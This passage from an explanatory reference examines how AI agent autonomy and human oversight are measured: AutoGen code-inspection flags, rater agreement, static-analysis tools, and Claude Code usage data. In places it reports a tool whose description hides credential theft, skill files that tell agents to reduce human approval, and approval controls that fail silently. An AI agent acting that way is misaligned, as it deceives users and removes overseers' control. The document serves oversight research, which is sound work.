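Cihon and colleagues concluded that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, including those for human oversight. Composio was an exception, because its code consistently overrode the default and ran agents' code outside Docker. If the finding holds more widely, framework developers have a lot of influence over how autonomous other people's agents are. Cihon and colleagues suggest that further measurements could inform proposals for responsible defaults.

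The consensus scores don't fit this conclusion well. According to Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024), AutoGen began running agents' code in Docker by default in version 0.2.8. Before that, it ran code on the local machine unless the user specified otherwise. But seven of the ten applications scored "higher" on environment, and the flag for that score is `use_docker=False`. If most developers had kept the Docker default, most applications would probably have scored "lower" or "middle".

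The scores for human in the loop are puzzling in a similar way. In AG2's version of the code, the default input mode depends on the type of agent. It is `TERMINATE` for the basic type, as AG2's *ConversableAgent* documents, `NEVER` for assistant agents, and `ALWAYS` for user proxies, which stand in for the user. If AutoGen had the same defaults at the time of the pilot, a developer who paired an assistant with a user proxy and changed nothing would have a mixture of modes, and so a "middle" score. However, only h2oGPT scored "middle".

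One possible explanation is that some applications used a version of AutoGen from before the change to Docker. Another is that the raters scored each platform by the least restrictive configuration it allows, or looked mainly at the agents that do the work, as they seem to have done for Dream Team. The finding about defaults could be true in any of these cases, but confirming it would require a count of how often developers left each setting unchanged, which the consensus scores don't provide.

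A rater also needs to know which version of the framework an application uses, because of the change to Docker. If the application's code never sets `use_docker`, its agents run code on the host machine under an older version and in a container under a newer one. The environment score should differ between versions, even though the application's code is the same.

### How well did the raters agree?

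The three raters didn't always choose the same level, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa. Kappa is a statistic for agreement between raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the raters always agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. Observed agreement is the proportion of pairs of raters who gave an application the same score, averaged over the applications. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each level's share of the ratings. If raters use three levels equally often, chance agreement is 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33. If they give "higher" 80% of the time and "middle" 20%, it is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68.

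Cihon and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 across all attributes, which they call substantial agreement. For single attributes, kappa ranges from 0.67 for orchestration down to 0.30 for actions, so the raters appear to have agreed little on what the applications could do.

But the figure for actions is partly due to a lopsided sample. The estimates below are this reference's own, made by using the consensus scores to estimate chance agreement and then solving the formula for observed agreement.

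| Attribute | Published kappa | Estimated chance agreement | Estimated observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 | 0.38 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 | 0.54 | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 0.54 | 82% |
| Observability | 0.47 | 0.50 | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 0.68 | 78% |
| All five together | 0.64 | 0.38 | 78% |

By this estimate, the raters agreed on actions almost as often as on orchestration (78% of the time against 80%). The kappas differ widely because eight of the ten applications scored "higher" on actions, so much of the agreement there could have been chance. The raters agreed least often on observability, not actions. These estimates are rough because Fleiss' kappa uses the raters' individual scores, which may have been distributed differently from the consensus scores.

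Statisticians call this effect the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* says it arises when one outcome is much more common than the others, or when a rater strongly favours one outcome. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that kappa can even be negative when observed and chance agreement are both high.

High observed agreement doesn't show that the raters could score actions reliably. Someone who wrote "higher" for every application without opening the code would have matched the consensus on eight out of ten. A sample with more applications at the lower levels would be needed to test whether raters can tell the levels apart.

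With only ten applications, kappa is also very sensitive to single ratings. Suppose all three raters gave seven applications "higher" on actions. On an eighth, two gave "higher" and one "lower", and on each of the last two, two gave "middle" and one "higher". This invented pattern fits the published consensus and produces a kappa of 0.30. If one rater had chosen "middle" instead of "higher" for one of the last two, kappa would have been 0.60.

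The overall figure of 0.64 may make the method look more reliable than it is, since the five separate kappas average only 0.54. If Cihon and colleagues pooled all the scores to calculate the overall figure, the raters' agreement on differences between attributes would have raised it. For example, applications tend to score high on actions and low on observability. The separate figures are therefore more useful for comparing two applications on the same attribute.

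It's also debatable whether 0.64 is good enough. *Measurement Without Validity*, a 2026 study by Caban, points out that the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement, 0.61, comes from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. Caban recommends Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores from three or more raters because, unlike Fleiss' kappa, it can treat a disagreement between "lower" and "higher" as worse than one between "middle" and "higher". Caban also proposes minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring risks and 0.80 for scores that decide whether someone may deploy a system. The pilot's alpha could be higher or lower than its kappa, depending on how far apart the raters were when they disagreed.

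Still, Cihon and colleagues reported more than many researchers do. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 of them included no statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

Most of the flags have definite values, so three people who look up the same setting should find the same thing. If observed agreement was only around 80%, the raters must have used a good deal of judgement. Cihon and colleagues describe some of the difficulties. Developers can add actions through custom tools or a second framework, an agent in a container may reach other systems through their programming interfaces, and logs that help a developer may be useless to a user. More detailed instructions might help raters judge the logs, but the first two problems require reading much more of the code.

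### Extensions since 2025

Nobody seems to have repeated the pilot with new raters or a larger sample of AutoGen applications. The closest extension is *How are AI agents used?* (2026) by Merlin Stein, one of the pilot paper's two lead authors. Stein examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools by their descriptions into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. The AutoGen flags lacked this distinction. The invoice agent's tool for reading invoices would be a perception tool, and its payment tool would be an action tool.

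Stein also classified the servers that provide the tools as narrow or general in purpose. A general-purpose server might let an agent control a web browser or run any code, while a narrow one might only let it use a single service. To check the model's labels, human experts labelled samples of 100 items each. They agreed with the model on 81% of labels for perception, reasoning and action, with a kappa of 0.7, and on 72% of labels for narrow or general purpose, with a kappa of 0.3. Again, the kappas differ much more than the raw agreement does. This may be partly because the categories were uneven, with about 86% of all the tools being narrow.

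The study covers only the impact half of the earlier taxonomy, and it uses "autonomy" differently. In the 2025 paper, the range of possible actions is an attribute of autonomy. Stein instead separates an agent's action space, which its tools define, from its autonomy, which depends on how someone configures the system, much as Feng and colleagues separate agency from autonomy. The 177,436 classifications therefore provide little information about oversight.

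Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, inspected 70 whole agent projects using a separate set of codes. AI agents helped find the relevant passages, and human researchers checked them and made the final decisions. When people re-examined 15 of the projects, they agreed with 94% of the original entries. This is raw agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with a kappa of 0.64. It is fairer to compare it with the pilot's estimated 78%, although Wei's categories may simply have been easier to apply.

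Wei's results partly match the pilot's. About 62% of Wei's projects ran tools on the host machine, either directly or in a separate process, without a container or stronger sandbox. Similarly, seven of the pilot's ten applications scored "higher" on environment. But 40% of Wei's projects kept no record of security events, whereas every application in the pilot had some form of logging or display. The standards differ, though, since ordinary debugging logs were enough for a "middle" score in the pilot. Wei also found explicit limits in the source code of several projects that seemed to let agents create deeply nested subagents. This supports inspecting code, because someone who read only the documentation would have overestimated those agents' autonomy.

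*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) inspected 157 open-source agent projects and found far more human control than the pilot did. Of the 156 projects whose agents could affect outside systems over a network, 143 had some approval or authorisation control. In the pilot, seven of the ten applications scored "higher" on human in the loop. The samples differ, and many of the projects in the newer study are coding assistants and personal assistants. The newer study also recorded whether a control existed anywhere in a project, while the pilot scored how the developers had set the agents to behave. A project that offers an approval prompt but leaves it off by default would count as having a control in the newer study and could score "higher" in the pilot.

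Dai and colleagues also found that 152 of the projects gave agents several routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. An agent might need approval to delete a file with a typed command but not through a plugin. A single human-in-the-loop score for the whole application would hide this difference. The orchestration flag has a similar weakness, because a limit may exist without covering the loop that needs it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated check for such gaps.

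The AutoGen flags are becoming obsolete. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* reported that Microsoft has put AutoGen into maintenance mode, with bug fixes but no new features. Microsoft (2026) describes its Agent Framework as AutoGen's successor. AG2's version of the original package is also in maintenance mode, according to AG2's *Code Execution*. The five attributes could still apply to newer agents, but raters would need new flags. For the coding agent Claude Code, Stein points to the default permissions in a settings file and to a mode that skips permission requests.

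## What can the code not show?

Some facts about an agent's autonomy are in its code but outside the settings that Cihon and colleagues checked, so a better method could find them. Others aren't in the code at all, because they depend on the model, on whoever launches the agent, or on systems that another organisation runs.

### Choices that come after the code

Orchestration code offers the model a list of tools and runs whichever one the model calls. It usually doesn't fix the order of the calls. If the invoice agent receives a bill from an unfamiliar supplier, the model might look the supplier up before paying, or it might pay straight away. The code permits both, so its scores can't show which will happen. Switching to a newer model could also change how the agent behaves without changing any flag.

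Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, trace the difficulty to conventional software analysis tools' assumption that the code determines how a program's components interact. In an agent, those interactions also depend on the model's output, which may differ on each run. Inspecting the code can therefore show what an agent could do, but not what it is likely to do. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge similar limits, including the effects of outside data and network connections. For example, if the supplier lookup service is offline, the model might stop or pay without checking the supplier.

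Settings can also arrive when someone starts the program. The invoice agent's developer might replace the fixed human-input setting with this line:

```
human_input_mode = os.getenv("INPUT_MODE", "TERMINATE")
```

The program now takes the mode from a value that the operator supplies at launch, and uses `TERMINATE` if there isn't one. The company launches the same files with `ALWAYS` during the day, when the agent consults a clerk at every step, and with `NEVER` at night, when it pays without consulting anyone. The correct score for human in the loop is "lower" by day and "higher" by night. A rater who has only the code in the repository would see the fallback value and probably choose "middle", which is wrong at both times.

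A score for this attribute therefore applies to a particular launch, not to a repository. Raters could ask for the launch settings as well as the code, or report the range of scores that the code allows.

A range would also suit platforms such as AutoGen Studio, whose users assemble their own agents. One user might build an assistant that can only search the web and consults her at every turn, while another might build one that runs code unattended. The platform's code allows both, and the users' choices may be stored where the rater never sees them. According to Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4*, a later version of AutoGen Studio also lets users pause a run, redirect the agents and change the team before resuming. So the amount of oversight can change during a task.

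### Agents and systems behind the visible one

One agent may consult a person while others never do, as in Dream Team. A clerk might approve a request to process the month's invoices, and three sub-agents might then make 200 payments without consulting anyone. A rater who searched the code for `ALWAYS` would find it in the first agent's settings, and the application would look closely supervised.

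The problem in this case comes from the method rather than the code, because the method gives one score to the whole application. The code also contains the sub-agents' settings, so a rater could avoid the problem by scoring each agent separately, unless the system creates its sub-agents during the run, as AutoBuild permits.

Tools are a harder problem because they connect an agent to systems whose code the rater doesn't have. The invoice agent's payment tool might be three lines of code that only send a request to a bank's server. The company's repository would look the same whether the bank holds large payments until a person confirms them or passes the request to its own agent.

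A tool's description can mislead too. Santra and colleagues give the example of a tool that is described as providing weather forecasts, and does provide them, but also sends the contents of a credentials file to an outside server. They cite earlier measurements in which MCP tools' descriptions didn't match their code in 10% to 13% of cases. Stein's study sorted tools by their descriptions, so some of the tools it counted as only reading data may do more, although a mismatch wouldn't always change a tool's category.

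Many companies keep their agents' code private. Cihon and colleagues expect these closed systems to differ in observability, since a company may keep logs for its developers without showing them to users. Without access to the code, an outsider can only read the documentation and watch how the agent behaves.

### When a setting is missing

When code sets no limit on rounds or replies, the AutoGen flags count it as unlimited, so whether the orchestration score is right depends on AutoGen's defaults. Cihon and colleagues don't name the version they inspected, but their flags belong to the older interface, v0.2.

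In that interface, a default limit usually applies when the code doesn't set one. AG2, whose package continues the v0.2 code, documents a default of 10 rounds for a group chat. For a single agent, an undated copy of Microsoft's code sets a default cap of 100 replies. The group chat's manager has its own reply limit, which AG2 sets by default to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. This is no limit in practice, but the 10-round default would still end the chat.

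A rater could easily have missed this. Microsoft's *agentchat.groupchat*, the reference page for the older interface, describes the round limit but gives no default. The paper also spells the setting `max_rounds`, while Microsoft and AG2 document it as `max_round`. An automated search for the paper's spelling would miss a limit a developer had set.

The flag for actions has the same weakness. An application scores "higher" if its code doesn't contain `code_execution_config=False`. But AG2's *agentchat.conversable_agent* lists that value as the basic agent's default, so a developer who wants an agent that can't run code doesn't need to write it. For the user proxy, however, AG2's *UserProxyAgent* lists code execution as enabled by default.

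| Missing setting | Score under the flags | Documented default |
|---|---|---|
| Round limit for a group chat | Higher (unbounded) | 10 rounds |
| Reply limit for a single agent | Higher (unbounded) | 100 replies in one copy of the code |
| Code execution for a basic agent | Higher (can run any code) | Off |
| Code execution for a user proxy | Higher (can run any code) | On |

The flags match the default only in the last row. If the pilot's raters scored orchestration or actions "higher" because a setting was absent, that score may be too high. The published results don't show how often that happened.

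Hou and colleagues, who built a tool for finding endless loops in agents, do the opposite and count a framework's default limit as a limit. An application that doesn't mention a limit can therefore count as unbounded under one method and bounded under the other. Counting the default is better, provided the rater knows which version of the framework the application uses.

It isn't always easy to establish which code an application runs. Microsoft's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* warns that Microsoft no longer controls the `pyautogen` package, and that releases since version 0.2.34 come from someone else. Two copies of an application that depends on `pyautogen` could therefore run code from different organisations, depending on when someone installed them.

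### Do the flags still work?

Microsoft announced AutoGen v0.4 in January 2025, a month before the full paper on code inspection appeared. Bansal, one of the paper's co-authors, introduced the new version in a talk, *AutoGen v0.4*. Microsoft's migration guide describes v0.4 as a complete rewrite with breaking changes, several of which affect the flags.

In v0.2, a developer gave the user proxy a human-input mode. In v0.4, the user proxy has no such setting, and the developer adds it to the team if a person should take part. Limits are now termination conditions, such as `MaxMessageTermination(10)`, which ends a conversation after ten messages. A separate type of agent executes code.

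Suppose a rater mechanically applied the old flags to a v0.4 application that stops after ten messages and can't run code. The application would score "higher" for both orchestration and actions, because the settings that would have lowered its scores no longer exist under their old names. The rater would find no flag for human in the loop.

The environment flag was incomplete even for v0.2. One of the guide's v0.2 examples runs code on the local machine by naming a "local" executor and doesn't contain the text `use_docker=False`.

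Defaults have also changed. In AutoGen v0.4, an assistant agent makes one round of tool calls unless the developer allows more, as Microsoft's guide to moving to Agent Framework shows. In Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, an agent continues automatically, according to a guide on Mintlify. So if the code doesn't mention a limit, the agent could stop after one round in AutoGen v0.4 but keep going in Agent Framework.

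Agent Framework also allows finer control over approval. *Human-in-the-loop approvals*, a set of developer notes from July 2026, includes a money-transfer tool that the developer has marked as always requiring approval. With this feature, the invoice agent could read invoices freely but would need a clerk's permission to pay them, a distinction the old input mode couldn't make.

But the notes warn that the feature can fail silently, letting a tool run without approval or run twice. They tell developers to test that an approved action happens exactly once and a rejected one never happens. A rater who finds the approval setting in the code has evidence that the developer intended a control, but not that the control works.

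AG2 also has a redesigned framework, which became version 1.0, and the original is now called "AG2 Classic", according to AG2's *Release History*. The flags should still fit AG2 Classic and applications that never moved from AutoGen v0.2. For anything newer, raters need new flags and a list of each framework's defaults.

### Permissions in plain language

Part of an agent's permissions may now be in files of ordinary prose. Many agents can load "skills", packages of instructions for particular kinds of task, which the model reads along with the user's request. A company might write in such a file that its invoice agent must ask a clerk before paying a new supplier. That rule works only if the model follows it, whereas an approval step in the orchestration code makes the program wait for an answer before it runs the tool.

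*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) found that about one in seventeen of 1.53 million skill files contained instructions that reduced human approval or other oversight.

Two agents with identical code can consult people at different rates because they load different instruction files. Raters could read these files too, but they should probably record written instructions separately from controls that software enforces. Counting both as "human in the loop" would give an instruction that works only if the model follows it the same weight as a control that doesn't depend on the model.

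### What better tools can find

Most of the problems with missing settings and sub-agents come from using a short list of flags. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can reveal much more by following how data and control move through the code. Researchers published several such tools for agents in 2026.

IAL-Scan, a tool by Hou and colleagues, examines orchestration. It translates code from eight frameworks into a common form and looks for paths that let an agent repeat itself. For each path, it checks whether the repetition can trigger costly operations or make the agent's stored messages grow, and whether an effective limit covers the path. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count if the outer loop can restart the inner one. A language model then reviews the results to remove false alarms.

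Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects. The tool reported 74 potential failures, and reviewers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one project, an assistant called the model again whenever it received an empty answer, adding a message to the history each time, with no limit on attempts. Without the language model's review, the tool would have reported the same 68 failures and 272 false alarms.

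Nearly 92% of IAL-Scan's reports were correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many endless loops the tool missed. It also leaves out repetition that is pointless but not visible in the code's structure, such as an agent that keeps rewriting the same good answer. Still, IAL-Scan found endless loops in fewer than 1% of the projects, while three of the pilot's ten applications scored as unbounded. The samples and criteria differ, but the AutoGen flags may well overstate how common unbounded agents are.

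*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a tool for finding security flaws, which relate to an agent's actions and environment. The tool scans Python code for places where a user's input or a model's output can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. It also checks configuration files for exposed passwords, overly broad file access and missing sandboxes (isolated areas for running code). On a benchmark of 22 samples, it found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 of the flaws, respectively.

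Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested Agent Audit on a small benchmark they built themselves, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The tool also doesn't follow data between functions, so it may miss the connection when one function receives a command from the model and passes it to another that runs it. It mainly covers Python and handles other programming languages only superficially. Both of the flaws it missed were in a non-Python sample.

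A harder test gave lower figures. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, wrote rules for two existing scanners using 229 published flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer. They then tested the rules on 217 other flaws. One scanner found 66.8% of these, up from 21.7% with its standard rules, and the other found 75.1%, up from 13.8%. But on current code, the new rules raised many false alarms that people had to sort through by hand.

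ACaM, the system by Santra and colleagues, is the most ambitious of these tools. It works out what each of an agent's tools can do from the tool's code and ignores the tool's description. First, static analysis identifies the agent's components and the channels between them, such as files, network connections and shared memory. It then traces where secrets and untrusted data can travel. A language model answers only the questions that the structure of the code can't settle, such as whether a condition checks someone's privileges. Its answers can't override anything static analysis has established.

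The final step combines the components, which matters because tools that are harmless alone can be harmful together. In one of the paper's examples, a news tool keeps its password for a news service in shared memory, and a second tool sends everything in that memory to a server that stores the user's preferences. The password therefore reaches a company that has no use for it, even though neither tool looks suspicious alone.

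ACaM achieved an F1 score of 0.983 on 24 agents that Santra and colleagues had labelled by hand. F1 combines the share of a tool's findings that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Static analysis alone scored 0.934, and the best results from language models alone averaged 0.814. However, 14 of the 24 agents were altered copies of the other 10, so the test covered less variety than 24 unrelated agents would have. On 43 unaltered agents, ACaM found 123 paths that could let someone run code or obtain credentials, and Santra and colleagues confirmed by hand that all of them existed. An analysis takes about a minute and costs less than a dollar.

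ACaM excludes code that modifies itself after deployment, components whose code isn't available (including remote services), obfuscated code, and code generated at runtime. It returns "unknown" when it can't resolve something, instead of treating it as safe. It can still miss a capability, for example when the program determines a file's name only at runtime. ACaM also assumes the worst about the model's choices, so if the model could pass data from one tool to another, ACaM assumes that it might. This suits a security review, but the result describes the most an agent could do, not how it normally behaves.

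None of these tools measures human approval well. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, comes closest with a system that looks for safeguards around each sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file. It found possible safeguards for only 12.88% of 23,866 operations in 67 projects. Dai and colleagues reported a much higher figure, but they counted projects with a control anywhere in them, not single operations. Cui's safeguards include lists of permitted commands and checks on input format, which don't involve a person. Cui also treats each finding as evidence that a safeguard may exist, not as proof that it works.

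The tools don't assign levels of autonomy, so someone would have to write rules for converting their findings into scores. With such rules, the tools could cover the five attributes roughly as follows.

| Attribute | What the tools could score | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | ACaM: whether tools can run code, start programs, use the network or write files. Agent Audit: dangerous operations within a function | What remote services do with a request |
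| **Environment** | Agent Audit: broad file access and missing sandboxes. ACaM: which files and services are within reach | Restrictions that the operator adds at deployment |
| **Orchestration** | IAL-Scan: loops without an effective limit | Pointless repetition within a limit |
| **Human in the loop** | Cui's system, in part: possible authorisation checks | Whether a person is involved, and for which actions |
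| **Observability** | None of them | What users can see of the agent's work |

The tools would improve the impact scores more than the oversight scores, where only orchestration has a dedicated tool. ACaM would need extending before it could score the pilot's applications, because it doesn't yet recognise how AutoGen defines agents and tools.

### Why no tool can settle every case

However well it is engineered, no tool can read any program and always report correctly whether it would ever make a payment. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, pays if the checker predicts it won't, and otherwise stops without paying. The checker would be wrong either way. This argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, and Rice's theorem of 1953 extends it to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.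 But the theorem rules out only a tool that handles every program, always gives an answer and is always right. A tool can still work if it sometimes returns "unknown", or if it raises false alarms but never misses a real danger. Many questions about ordinary programs are also easy to answer. For example, if the invoice agent's code fixes a limit of 12 rounds and each round has a time limit, the run must end, whatever the model does.

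## What do measurements of running agents add?

Run-time measurements capture what an agent's code does not determine, such as the model's decisions and the operator's launch settings, but only someone who can observe the runs can make them. Anthropic can observe a great many runs because it develops both the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses usage from late 2025 and early 2026.

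Anthropic's data came from two sources. It sees agents built by thousands of customers through its public API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude, but only as separate tool calls that it can't reliably link into sessions. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

The study uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. This combines two things that Händler and Cihon et al. mostly keep separate, so a high figure could mean that the agent chose its own steps, that nobody was supervising it, or both.

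### How long Claude Code works before it stops

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable, so the growth occurred in a very small share of turns.

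The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people came back from the holidays to more narrowly defined tasks.

Turn duration is a weak proxy for autonomy. A faster model finishes the same task sooner without being less independent. Anthropic had just released a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the turn consisted only of generating output. Subagents that work in parallel also shorten turns, while harder tasks lengthen them. Duration also doesn't show how closely the user supervised the agent, since a user might watch every minute of a long turn or walk away during a short one.

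Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause of the increase, because it was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. That is reasonable, but the increase might look smooth anyway if users moved to each new model gradually. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have been granting the agent more independence, or it may have needed less help.

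### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

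Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step (in the loop), so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (on the loop). The AutoGen flags would register only the change in approvals, because none of them records how often a user interrupts.

The figures don't show that experienced users supervise well, though. These users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. People who use the agent that heavily might have trusted it more even in their first week.

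Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. A rater reading the orchestration code would find few of these stops. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

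### Ratings of a million tool calls

Claude rated 998,481 tool calls, randomly sampled from the public API, for risk and autonomy on scales of 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings in each group.

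| Group of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most calls were low-risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Few groups were high on both, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real attacks. The risk and autonomy ratings don't rise and fall together, which matters for setting oversight.

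About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Calls on highly complex tasks had some human involvement less often (67%) than calls on the simplest tasks (87%).

These are percentages of calls, not of agents or tasks. Suppose that in each run the invoice agent makes 124 lookups and checks, then one payment that the company can't reverse. Only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, yet every run ends with one. Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit files repeatedly.

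Claude rated the actions without fixed criteria for each level, so Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons between actions rather than as absolute measurements. Claude also saw only the context of each call, so it couldn't tell whether a cryptocurrency trade was real or simulated, or whether a person would check the result later. Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, but they validated the classifications against internal data where they could.

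That validation found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a call may contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. The 73% is therefore best read as an upper limit on visible human involvement, which leaves at least 27% of calls, or about 270,000, without any. The true level of oversight could be higher, since people may review the agent's work outside the visible context. A Claude model may also share some blind spots with the Claude agents it rates.

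### Later usage figures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) followed in June and covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Its measure is closer to decision-making than turn duration is. A model lists the meaningful decisions in each session, separates planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it), and attributes each decision to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

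The study also counts the agent's actions per prompt, which doesn't depend directly on how fast the model runs. The average was around 10, but it was about 8 when the user made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Users whom the classifier rated as experts at their task averaged about 12 actions per prompt, and novices about 5. These figures leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People are presumably least involved in those runs.

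OpenAI's figures suggest that people may have little attention to give each agent. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day in October 2026, up from 0.5. That is about 46 hours of work a day, which nobody can watch step by step, however short each turn is. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least sixteen.

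Companies that don't make the models can also get such data. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code's telemetry (automatic usage records) with GitHub records to study turn duration and human involvement. A company could collect similar data on the agents its own staff use.

### A score from an agent's task log

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single score that an operator can calculate continuously while an agent runs. The paper distinguishes three ways an agent can share a task with someone else. In delegation, another party hands the agent the task. In consultation, the agent asks for information, a preference or approval before it continues. In collaboration, both sides plan or carry out the task together.

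Collaboration doesn't enter the formula, which has two components:

```
initiative rate   = tasks the agent generated / all tasks
consultation rate = tasks that needed consultation / all tasks

autonomy score    = w1 × initiative rate + w2 × (1 − consultation rate)
```

The weights w1 and w2 can't be negative and must add up to 1. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a clerk gives the invoice agent two tasks, and the agent generates eight more as it works and consults the clerk on three of the ten. Its initiative rate is 0.8 and its consultation rate is 0.3, so with equal weights it scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.75. The table compares it with two of the earlier invoice systems: the overnight script and the agents that consult the clerk on every action.

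| System | Initiative rate | Consultation rate | Score with equal weights | Score with w1 = 0.2, w2 = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Overnight script | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Agents that always consult | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the script, which never consults anyone, gets the same score as the agents, which always do. With more weight on consultation, the script ranks as the most autonomous of the three. Trumpler and colleagues intend the weights to vary with the setting, so two companies' scores are comparable only if both use the same weights. Publishing the two rates separately would be more informative.

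The score also depends on how finely an agent divides its work. If the invoice agent split each of its eight tasks in two but still consulted the clerk on only three, its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.86 for the same work. An agent may also consult another AI system instead of a person, as in Feng and colleagues' medical example.

### The simulated supply chain

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a standard simulation of a supply chain in which beer passes from a factory to a distributor, then a wholesaler, then a retailer. An order takes at least four weeks to arrive, and each firm pays €1 for every unit it holds in stock and €2 for every unit it owes. Small changes in customers' demand tend to cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

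An agent built on a language model ran each firm for ten simulated weeks. The researchers set its autonomy at one of five levels by changing its instructions, which ranged from putting the user in charge of every decision to telling the agent to work entirely by itself. They changed one firm's instructions at a time and kept the others at the middle level. They did twelve runs for each level at each of the four firms, or 240 in total.

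The autonomy scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.83 and only a few low values, even though a fifth of the runs used the most restrictive instructions. Either the instructions controlled the agents poorly or the score isn't very sensitive to them. The task system may have contributed to the high scores, because each agent began with three given goals, so one that added seven tasks of its own had an initiative rate of 0.7 whatever its instructions.

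The link between autonomy and cost was weak and differed between firms. The change in cost below is the regression's estimate for a score 0.1 higher.

| Firm | Mean cost | Change in cost per 0.1 of autonomy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€20 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€21 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€6 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€7 | 0.018 |

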